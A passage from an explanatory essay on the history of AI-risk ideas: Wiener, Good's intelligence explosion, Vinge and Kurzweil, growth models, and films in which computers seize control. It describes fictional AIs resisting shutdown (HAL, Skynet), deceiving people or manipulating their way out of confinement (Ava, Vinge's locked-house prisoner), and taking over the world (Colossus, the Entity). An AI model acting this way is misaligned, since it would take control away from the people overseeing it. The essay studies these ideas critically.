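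The humanoids bear no grudge and never break their instructions as they understand them. Humanity survives in perfect safety but has permanently lost control.

### Wiener's technical warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) used the old fables to explain a problem with machines that learn.

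He began with the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, which he complained had led many people to laugh at Butler's predictions. His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). It scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and chose the move with the highest score. From time to time it reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit those that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had supplied the factors but could no longer foresee its strategy.

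Speed made this worse, because a machine may finish a task long before anyone understands what it is doing. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) describes speed as the most basic reason Wiener gave for technology escaping control. He did not think an off switch solved the problem, because someone with a hand on the switch may not know when to press it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which people may have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because their bodies do not tell them what position they are in. He added that if the apprentice had had to look up the spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

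Wiener gave two examples of his own. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight a nuclear war would have to practise on a war game, because enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country.

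Forty years earlier, Čapek had imagined something very like the bottle factory. At the end of *R.U.R.*, the Robots report that they have dug up a billion tons of coal and are running nine million spindles day and night. They no longer have room for everything they have made, and Alquist asks whom it is for.

Wiener concluded that, before starting a machine too fast to interrupt, people should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, notes that Wiener's article overlaps strongly with later discussions of AI risk.

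Wiener cites the genie in the *Arabian Nights* as an example of magic that takes people too literally, but that genie is simply hostile and has sworn to kill the fisherman who frees him. Wiener also wrote about slavery, though not to predict an uprising. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek slaves had ended up managing their duller Roman masters. He returned to the subject in his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), warning in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019) that the future will not be "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on us.

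### Which plot is closer to the alignment problem

The literal servant resembles modern AI more closely than the rebel does, and Wiener's war machine resembles it more closely than any of the fables. The apprentice gets into trouble because his instruction is obeyed too literally, but modern language models are fairly good at working out what people mean, as Thorstad found when he tried Russell's cancer example on GPT-4o. The war machine learns from a score rather than an instruction. The score stands in for what its makers want, as it did for the system that learned to stand the red Lego brick on its end. Such a machine could understand what its makers want and still pursue a high score.

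Literal obedience could look like a revolt from the outside. In a story from 1947, Sledge's humanoids fight off his attempt to change them because it would interfere with their instructions, which is an example of instrumental convergence. The difference between obedience and revolt might not matter to the people harmed, but it should matter to an engineer, because better treatment of the creature might have saved Frankenstein's family, while better treatment of the humanoids would not have helped Sledge.

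The revolt plot is still useful, because *R.U.R.* explains better than any of the stories about obedience why people would keep building something that frightened them. When Domin's colleagues look for someone to blame, Busman rejects the idea that the management controls the output and tells them, "It's the demand that controls the output."

It is harder to establish why the revolt became the better-known plot. *R.U.R.* helped. It opened in New York in October 1922, and Blackbird's *Producer's Note* (2022), a reprint from the 1923 edition, reports "an immediate and enthusiastic welcome". A producer has reason to exaggerate a play's success, but the word *robot* spread around the world. Mihm credits the play with starting a genre of machine revolts, which Reade's novels had failed to do thirty years earlier. The timing probably mattered too, since the Russian Revolution was only a few years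 old.

A revolt is also easier to stage. Radius can make speeches, hate people and lead an army, whereas a playwright could show little of Wiener's bottle factory beyond a bankrupt owner and a large stock of bottles. Čapek was also writing for a general audience, while Wiener was writing for scientists.

The story of the apprentice was well known, though. Millions of people have seen Walt Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), in which Mickey Mouse plays the part. They see an army of brooms march over Mickey after he tries to stop them with an axe, and can easily forget that the brooms are following his order to fetch water.

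## The intelligence explosion and the singularity

Wiener worried about machines that learn faster than people can follow. Some of his contemporaries asked what would happen once machines were better than people at everything, including designing machines. For decades, few people outside mathematics and science fiction came across the idea. Then the novelist Vernor Vinge called it the singularity, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in a popular book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), that it would happen in 2045.

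### Turing and von Neumann

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) predicted that intellectuals would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. The machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

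*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from 1951, in which Turing considered whether people could keep the machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even if they could, he thought, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Turing was bothered by the thought of needing an off switch, while Wiener's doubts about it were practical.

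Apart from the remark about conversation, neither passage explains how machines would keep improving. The next text that people usually cite explains even less. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend, a mathematician and pioneer of computing, about how technology kept accelerating and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam gave the idea one sentence and did not elaborate.

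In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Ulam's sentence applies the word to history, but it does not mention intelligent machines or make clear whether the word was his or von Neumann's, so it is weak evidence that von Neumann foresaw superintelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the paper that did the most to spread the term, Vinge (1993) concluded that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress. Ulam also recalled that von Neumann usually forecast political and military events well, but had considered a calamity soon after the Second World War extremely likely.

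### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war, supplied the missing mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The human baby had taken billions of years to evolve, but only a million of those years were in human form, so he expected the remaining steps to be comparatively easy. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times as much as one with a lizard's, but one with the intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, at which point there would be "an explosive development in science".

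Good was cheerful about this. He wanted a single machine under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to decide at a summit conference to join together, which he called a possible route to world government. He guessed the date would be 1978.

The famous version came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This is close to superintelligence as most writers now use the word. His argument runs as follows:

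1. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could. If humans had designed it, it could design one better than itself.
4. The better machine could do the same, and so could each of its successors.
5. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

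Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often drop this condition when they quote him, which makes the sentence read as a promise. The online collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* article, on organism.earth, omits it, as does the quotation in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis of the argument.

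Good opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

### What the argument assumes

Chalmers restates the argument for an intelligence explosion to show critics which premises they would have to deny. He uses AI+ for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one that exceeds that human in intelligence by at least as much as the human exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, so there will be AI++. He allows for "defeaters" that could prevent this, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back or a decision not to build the machines. The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that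 people can compare between systems, which some critics reject.

Even if intelligence is such a quantity, Good's third step is hasty. Thousands of engineers design a modern computer, using factories and decades of accumulated knowledge, so a machine could be cleverer than any living engineer and still be worse at designing computers than the whole industry. The usual answer is that people could run many copies of the machine. Chalmers mentions that in 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff considered a "population explosion" of artificial researchers.

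The fourth step has a bigger gap. A series can rise forever and still stay below a fixed limit. If the first machine has an intelligence of 1, the second 1.5, the third 1.75, and so on, every machine designs a better one but none reaches 2. An explosion requires that the improvements not shrink like this, and Good gives little reason to think they won't, beyond his general optimism about how cheaply people could make machines more intelligent once they had built an intelligent one.

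The machine also might not want a successor. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead. His reply works only if the machine regards the improved version as itself, or cares more about its task than about who does it.

### The growth equations

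Whether the process explodes depends on how much each gain helps to produce the next one. Let *I* stand for capability, measured as a multiple of some starting level, and *t* for time in years. The simplest assumption is that capability grows in proportion to its current level:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*

The solution is *I* = *I*₀e^(*kt*), where *I*₀ is the starting capability and *k* is the growth rate. Capability grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest, but never becomes infinite. If *I*₀ = 1 and *k* = 0.1 per year, capability doubles about every 6.9 years and takes about 69 years to reach 1,000.

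Now suppose that more capable machines are also better at making improvements, so that the percentage growth rate rises along with capability. Then:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*²

Dividing both sides by *I*² and integrating gives 1/*I* = 1/*I*₀ − *kt*, which rearranges to:

*I* = *I*₀ / (1 − *kI*₀*t*)

The denominator reaches zero when *t* = 1/(*kI*₀). With the same starting numbers as before, this happens after ten years, and capability goes to infinity as that date approaches.

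| Years from the start | Capability if d*I*/d*t* = *kI* | Capability if d*I*/d*t* = *kI*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half and the third one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on AI risk, used the same pattern in a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes. He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, measured in time as the workers experience it. Once the workers are computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Solomonoff had made a similar argument in 1985.

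Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and separates it from Good's intelligence explosion. Machines could think ever faster without becoming more intelligent in other ways, or the reverse.

Growth could also be proportional to *I* raised to some other power *p*. Capability diverges whenever *p* is greater than 1, but at *p* = 1.1, with the other numbers unchanged, this takes a hundred years instead of ten. Below 1, growth is slower than exponential. So a small change in *p*, which nobody can measure directly, makes the difference between an explosion within a decade, one in a century and none. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement comes from putting better algorithms and more computing power back into the work. He noted that few people had tried to formalize Good's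 thesis.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so an equation that predicts infinite capability in ten years must stop being accurate before then. Chalmers points to limits set by relativity, quantum mechanics and the finite supply of energy. Machines would probably meet more practical limits first, since they would need chips and electricity, and many experiments can't be hurried. If half the time on a research project is spent waiting for results, even a machine that did all its thinking instantly would finish the project only twice as fast. In a note published with Good's 1962 essay, the editor similarly warned that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time.

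A machine could still be dangerous even if these limits keep its capability finite. In the example, capability is already at 100 with five weeks to go, and a process that stopped there would have left people far behind. Chalmers thinks the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the limits of what physics allows.

### Vinge's thirty years

Chalmers credits Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, with introducing the term *singularity* in a 1983 opinion article. Vinge made a fuller case in the 1993 paper, which he wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In the abstract, he predicts that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, and adds, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

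Vinge's thirty-year forecast ran out in 2023. But he knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such forecasts for thirty years, so he also gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If he were wrong, he wrote, computer hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate its increasingly complicated design, and nothing would ever "wake up".

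Vinge admired Good's argument but thought Good had avoided its worst consequence, which was that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge did not think people could keep such a machine confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring about an escape. He was also doubtful about building in rules like Asimov's, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

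Vinge thought governments could not stop the process for the same reason. Automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country which banned it would only ensure that somebody else developed it first. This extends Busman's remark about demand in *R.U.R.* to states. It is a good argument that stopping would be hard, but Vinge treats it as showing that stopping would be impossible, even though governments sometimes agree to limit weapons that would give each of them an advantage.

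Vinge's thought experiment about the locked house is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. That assumption is natural for a person but needs an argument for a machine. Instrumental convergence is an attempt to provide one, but Vinge does not discuss the idea, even under another name.

Vinge was more careful about what superintelligence would be like. He noted that most speculation was about something like a human mind running very fast, which he called weak superhumanity. He thought that running a dog's mind at high speed through a thousand years of dog life would probably not produce any human insight. Strong superhumanity would be a mind that differed from ours as ours differs from a dog's, and he did not claim to know what it would do.

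### A wall in front of the novelists

It is hard to write a novel about such a mind if nobody can say what it would do. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effects of the singularity, because their work was to think through what technology might make possible. They increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon, and even an empire covering a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humanity.

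Vinge's own novels work around the difficulty of imagining life after the singularity. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people who have skipped ahead through time find that the rest of humanity has vanished, and they argue about whether it died or became something greater. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) changes the laws of physics so that superintelligence is possible only in the outer parts of the galaxy. Humans can still have adventures elsewhere, but some of them wake an ancient and hostile intelligence that threatens the rest.

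The idea of an intelligence explosion also appeared in fiction before mathematicians wrote about it. Chalmers names John W. Campbell's short story "The Last Evolution" (1932) as a forerunner. In his 1965 article, Good remarked that people seldom raised the problem of controlling an ultraintelligent machine outside science fiction, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

The director Stanley Kubrick soon consulted Good about computers for the science fiction film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. An article reproduced on the Longterm Wiki credits the film's computer, HAL, mainly to Good, ahead of Kubrick and his co-writer, Arthur C. Clarke. That is probably too generous, since Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was the film's main adviser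 on AI. Although Good, who had named the intelligence explosion, was on the set, the film does not show one. HAL resists being switched off but never designs a better computer.

Broderick (2012), also a science-fiction writer, complains that people give von Neumann and Good credit that Vinge deserves. Whether he is right depends on which idea they are being credited with. Good described the intelligence explosion long before Vinge, who quoted him at length, but Vinge has a much better claim to the idea that the singularity is a point beyond which we can't predict the future.

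### Kurzweil's date, and three meanings of one word

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the singularity to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that information technology improves exponentially, and that each generation of tools speeds up work on the next. He expected human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and the singularity in 2045. He predicted that the machine intelligence created in that year alone would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeated both predictions, with 2029 as the date for human-level AI.

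Kurzweil is more hopeful than Vinge because he expects people to merge with machines. He thinks that by 2045 people will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold by connecting their brains to computers. Critics often call this belief a religion.

Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by choosing a very large number and working out when his exponential curve would pass it. A different number would have produced a different year. As the first growth equation shows, an exponential curve gets steeper but its percentage growth is constant, so no year is a turning point. His curve is therefore no reason to expect an abrupt change in 2045.

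Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity in 2007, and Chalmers recommends the distinction. The accelerating-change school, which includes Kurzweil, believes that technology improves faster and faster in a fairly regular way. The event-horizon school, named after the boundary of a black hole that no light from inside can cross, follows Vinge in holding that people cannot foresee what happens after minds greater than their own arrive. The intelligence-explosion school follows Good, and Chalmers considers an intelligence explosion the central meaning of "singularity".

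People can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Kurzweil's curves could continue for a century with human engineers doing all the design work, which would be acceleration without an intelligence explosion. Wiener's checkers program was already unpredictable to the man who wrote it, though it could improve only its own game. And an intelligence explosion would not make everything unpredictable, just as a chess player who cannot guess a program's next move can still be confident that it will beat her.

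The three meanings are easy to confuse, partly because Vinge's paper contains all of them. He starts from the acceleration of technology, argues that superhuman minds would create still greater ones, and concludes that our models of the future will fail. But each claim needs its own evidence. A chart of falling computer prices supports the claim about acceleration, but not the claim that machines will learn to design their successors.

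Some of the early forecasts have already failed. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, having earlier guessed 1978. In 1996 Yudkowsky expected the singularity by 2021, but he later withdrew both the estimate and the argument from hardware behind it. Vinge's range and Kurzweil's dates have not yet passed. Chalmers was more cautious in 2010 and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The failed forecasts do not refute Good's argument, which does not specify a date.

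### September 2026

By late 2026, researchers were arguing about whether the feedback that Good described had begun. In September, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers about a possible intelligence explosion. The researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That same month, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the existing feedback loops were too weak to sustain themselves.

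A loop of this kind can still speed up progress. Suppose that people improve an AI system by 10%, that the better system helps them find another 5%, and that this gain leads to another 2.5%. If each gain keeps producing another half its size, the total approaches 20% and won't go beyond that until people add something new. AI has doubled the gain from their original work, but growth still depends on them. If each gain produced another at least as large, the total would keep growing without limit, even if people stopped contributing.

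The two papers are therefore compatible, because a loop that is too weak in 2026 might be strong enough in 2028. AI systems that could do months of research without help would raise the fraction of each gain that carries over to the next. The fraction would fall if researchers used up the easy improvements first, or if they spent most of their time waiting for chips and experiments.

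## Computers that take control, in fiction from the Cold War to 2026

Few films about computers that take control depend on an intelligence explosion. In the famous Cold War films, people give the computer its power, often including control of nuclear missiles, and then find it hard to take that power back.

### HAL and the secret mission

HAL runs every system on the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), including the life support of three hibernating crew members. It reports a fault in the antenna, but the two astronauts who are awake can't find one, so they shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL. It reads their lips through the window. HAL then kills one of them outside the ship, switches off the sleepers' life support and locks out the survivor, Dave Bowman. He gets back in through an emergency airlock he opens by hand, then pulls out HAL's modules one by one while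 it sings "Daisy Bell".

The film never explains HAL's motive, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year does. HAL's makers built it to report information accurately, but its orders are to hide the mission's real purpose from the two astronauts. HAL can satisfy both requirements by killing the crew, because it would then have nobody to lie to. Asimov's robot Speedy, by contrast, ran in circles when two of his rules conflicted.

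In an early draft of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer was a humanoid robot called Socrates. Its designer told it to turn off the oxygen to two sleeping people, and it refused, citing Asimov's First Law. In the finished film, HAL shuts off life support to the hibernating astronauts without being told to.

The Cold War enters HAL's story mainly through official secrecy, and HAL controls no missiles. Stanley Kubrick had already made a film about nuclear weapons, *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which a Soviet doomsday machine will wipe out life on Earth if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. Nobody can switch it off, because an off switch would weaken the deterrent. The machine has no intelligence, but the film gives a reason why governments might build something they can't stop.

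### Colossus, which keeps the peace

The American government has a similar reason for giving a computer control in *Colossus* (1966), a novel by D. F. Jones, who had served as a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War. Joseph Sargent filmed it as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). The president hands the nuclear arsenal to a computer deep in the Rocky Mountains, hoping that an unemotional machine will keep the peace better than people can. The computer is impregnable, which protects it from enemy sabotage but also prevents its designer, Charles Forbin, from sabotaging it when he needs to.

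Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two computers start exchanging mathematics, beginning with two times one, and quickly reach a level that no human can follow. When the alarmed governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link, but in the film the American missile still destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town.

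The computers in *Colossus* then merge and take over the world, with Colossus as its government. Good had thought that a merger of American and Russian machines might lead to world government.

Colossus wants to prevent war, the job its makers gave it. In a worldwide broadcast it offers people "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead". When Forbin's colleagues try to overload it with a test program, it has the programmers responsible shot. The two governments secretly start replacing their missiles' triggers with fakes, so it detonates two missiles as punishment, killing thousands. It tells Forbin that in time people will love it. "Never!" he answers, though the novel closes with a less certain "Never?" People defeat Colossus only in a sequel, with help from Mars.

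Of the Cold War stories, *Colossus* comes closest to the existential-risk argument. The machine pursues the goal its makers chose, resists interference because it would obstruct that goal, and takes control permanently without wanting to exterminate anyone. Jack Williamson's humanoids did the same to keep people safe, but without nuclear weapons.

Not many people saw *Colossus*. It cost $2 million and took about $309,000 in the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked, while *WarGames* later took about $125 million worldwide. Frame Rated's review *WARGAMES (1983)* calls *Colossus* an "unaccountably near-forgotten little masterwork". The Decoder's *Artificial intelligence movies* nevertheless describes it as an influential model for *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. It clearly resembles at least *The Terminator*, though that doesn't prove that anyone borrowed from it.

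### The false alarms, and *WarGames*

In the late 1950s, the United States began using an air-defence system called SAGE, whose computers combined radar reports and helped guide fighters towards approaching bombers. In *The Closed World* (1996), a study of computers in Cold War America, the historian Paul Edwards devotes a chapter to SAGE and relates fictional computers such as HAL and Colossus to real military systems like it.

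Missiles left much less time to respond than bombers did. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, American radar in the early 1960s could give about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and later satellites 25 to 30. The president might have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. This was an argument for letting machines do more, since people are slow and may panic or refuse.

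The machines made mistakes too. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. On 9 November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet attack somehow got into the live warning display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that an aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the details are less certain than the fact that there was an alarm.

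NORAD's computer routinely sent out messages giving the number of missiles launched as 000. In June 1980 it began replacing some of the zeros with twos, apparently because of a faulty 46-cent chip. Bomber crews started their engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter to expect more false alarms but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible.

*WarGames* (1983) begins with officials removing those safeguards. Many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys in a surprise drill, so NORAD replaces them with a computer called WOPR. Frame Rated points out that the officers show the weakness that supporters of automation wanted to avoid, though a viewer may reasonably prefer an officer who hesitates to destroy a city.

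In the film *WarGames* (1983), David Lightman, a teenage hacker looking for new computer games, accidentally dials into WOPR, the military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR cannot tell the game from reality. It fills NORAD's screens with imaginary Soviet bombers and submarines, and when the generals decide not to retaliate, it tries to work out the launch codes itself. The generals are afraid to disconnect it because the missiles will launch automatically if it shuts down.

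WOPR's only goal is to win, like that of Wiener's war machine, but the film ends more cheerfully than his warning. David and WOPR's creator, Stephen Falken, make the computer play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games always end in a draw. It then simulates every nuclear war it can generate, finds no winner and stops playing.

The trick works only because WOPR doesn't count a war that destroys both sides as a win. If its programmers had defined victory as having more missiles left than the enemy, it could have played any number of games of noughts and crosses and still launched. Falken leaves WOPR's goal unchanged, and he is lucky that the goal was harmless once WOPR understood nuclear war.

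The film's false attack closely resembles the alarm of 1979, and Gizmodo discusses the two together. NORAD responded to the real alarm by building a $16 million test centre elsewhere, so that simulations could not reach the warning system again. In both cases people avoided disaster by looking for evidence that did not come from the faulty computer. Brzezinski's aide learned that the other sensors had detected no attack, and Falken persuades the generals to wait until they can ask the bases on the target list whether they have been hit.

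### Skynet

*Terminator 2* (1991), the sequel to *The Terminator* (1984), explains how the computer system Skynet came to power. A company, Cyberdyne, fits American stealth bombers with computers that fly them perfectly without crews. Congress then funds Skynet, which takes over strategic defence on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators try to shut it down, it launches missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back and kill its enemies at home.

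KQED's *‘Open the Pod Bay Door, HAL’* puts the toll of Skynet's nuclear war at three billion deaths. Existing nuclear arsenals make this plot easy to write, because Skynet does not need to invent a weapon, earn money or deceive anybody. Two governments have already built the weapons, and one of them has connected its own to Skynet.

In the Terminator films, the military AI Skynet judges all humans to be a threat to its survival and spends decades hunting them with robots. When the human resistance defeats it in 2029, it sends a cyborg back to 1984 to kill the mother of the resistance leader, but she crushes the cyborg in a hydraulic press. In the second film she helps to destroy Cyberdyne's research, which should prevent Skynet from being built, but later films either postpone the war or replace Skynet with another military AI, Legion. This fits Vinge's view that stopping one developer only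 leaves the job to another, though a better explanation is probably that the studios wanted to make more films.

No government gave computers as much control over nuclear weapons as the governments in these films did. In the United States, people still had to decide whether to launch after a warning. The Soviet Perimeter system, which dates from the 1980s, was more automated. If it lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, it left the last step to a few officers in a bunker, who could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles.

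People had better reason to distrust the warning computers. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan criticized officials for blaming the false alarms on chips and tapes instead of on their design of the system. The alarms came at fairly quiet moments, and Sagan thought that a similar one during a crisis or a Soviet missile test could have ended much worse.

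### *The Matrix* and the comfortable prisoner

After the Cold War, as KQED notes, nuclear annihilation became rare on screen outside the *Terminator* films. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won a war against humans. Humans blackened the sky during the war to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines now grow people in pods and use their bodies for energy. They occupy these people's minds with a simulation of the late twentieth century, which most of the prisoners believe is real.

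Digital Trends contrasts the machines' treatment of humans in *The Matrix* with Skynet's plan to kill everyone. The film gives a vivid picture of permanent disempowerment, in which billions of people live what seem to be ordinary lives but decide nothing that matters. Cypher, one of the few who escape, wants to go back. He knows that the steak he is eating in the simulation does not exist, but he betrays his friends so that he can keep eating it. His attitude resembles that of the contented Erewhonians in Butler's novel, who expected to become the machines' well-treated pets.

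The film's bad physics is useful to the plot. Machines that could get their energy elsewhere would not need people, and the hero, Neo, would have nobody to rescue. He learns to break the rules of the simulation and fights the programs that police it. In the last film of the original trilogy (2003), the machines have an alignment problem of their own, because one of these programs, Agent Smith, has begun to copy himself and ignore their orders. Neo makes peace with the machines by helping them fight Smith.

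### Software that people trust

In the 1970 film, Forbin outwits Colossus for a while by pretending that a colleague, Cleo Markham, is his mistress. Colossus watches him day and night but agrees to leave the couple alone in bed, where they plot against it. In several films since 2013, characters instead become intimate with the computer itself.

In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man called Theodore buys an operating system, Samantha, to organise his email, and falls in love with her voice. In *AI might be watching you, but here are some ways you can watch AI*, a list of films for the Associated Press, Coyle and Bahr (2026) describe her "mandatory devotion to her operator". But she later admits that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. Then she and the other operating systems leave for somewhere she can't explain to him.

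*Her* is unusual because its machine, Samantha, outgrows people but does them little harm beyond heartbreak. She takes no power from anyone, and nobody defeats her. Jonze also gets past Vinge's opaque wall by keeping the audience with Theodore, so the film never has to show what a superintelligence would do next.

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the head of a search-engine company, invites a young employee, Caleb, to his remote house to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. Nathan later admits that he was really testing whether Ava could get Caleb to help her escape. He had designed her face from Caleb's pornography searches. Caleb does help her, by reprogramming the locks. Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and Ava walks out, leaving Caleb locked inside.

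Ava's escape in Garland's *Ex Machina* is close to Vinge's thought experiment about the prisoner and the slow-witted masters, except that Ava offers affection where Vinge's prisoner offers helpful advice. Garland also gives Ava a reason to leave, which Vinge left out. Nathan has scrapped her predecessors and intends to wipe her memory. Her grievance is at least as good as that of Frankenstein's creature, but it doesn't explain why she abandons Caleb. She may hate him, or she may simply have no further use for him, which is nearer to the indifference that worries philosophers.

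In *M3GAN* (2022), the servant that takes its orders too literally is a doll. Gemma, an engineer at a toy company, tells it to protect her orphaned niece, Cady, from physical and emotional harm. The doll kills a neighbour's dog that bit Cady, then the neighbour, and causes the death of a boy who bullied her, while the company rushes to launch the product. For most of the film the plot resembles that of "With Folded Hands", in which robots also take an order to protect people too far, though the doll has only one child to protect. Towards the end the doll announces that it is now its own primary user and revolts, and Gemma and Cady stop it by fighting it physically with the help of an older robot.

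In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), a military robot built from stolen designs goes on the run, and Gemma revives the doll to fight it. The human villain is a campaigner against AI who has secretly been using the military robot to frighten governments into restricting the technology. *Companion* (2025) is also about a robot controlled by a human. The robot, Iris, discovers that her boyfriend has rented her, sets her intelligence with his phone, and has altered her so that she will kill a rich man for him. By the time she steals the phone and raises her intelligence to the maximum, the audience is on her side.

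The Entity, the AI in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), has no face or body. It began as an American cyberweapon for sabotaging a Russian submarine and has since spread into the computer systems of banks, armies and intelligence services around the world. It can alter any digital record, so officials copy their files onto paper with typewriters. In one scene it imitates an ally's voice over the radio and sends the hero, Ethan Hunt, the wrong way. Governments know how dangerous it is, but most of them want to control it.

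In *The Final Reckoning* the Entity starts taking over the world's nuclear arsenals. It plans to begin a war and survive in a secure digital vault. The Entity is the newest kind of villain, but it uses the same weapons as Skynet did forty years earlier. Humanity's survival again depends on someone unplugging a device. Hunt's team defeats the Entity by luring it onto a small drive and unplugging the drive at exactly the right instant.

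Older plots have survived elsewhere. In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, which reached American cinemas in 2026, a man from the future recruits strangers in a diner to stop a rogue AI. In *Mercy* (2026), a detective has 90 minutes to persuade an AI judge that he did not murder his wife, or he will be executed. Here too, the state has deliberately given the machine its power. The newest film on Coyle and Bahr's list, which the Associated Press published in July 2026, is the cartoon *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021). In it, a phone assistant turns on humanity, and a family defeats it with the help of a dog that the assistant's robots can't identify.

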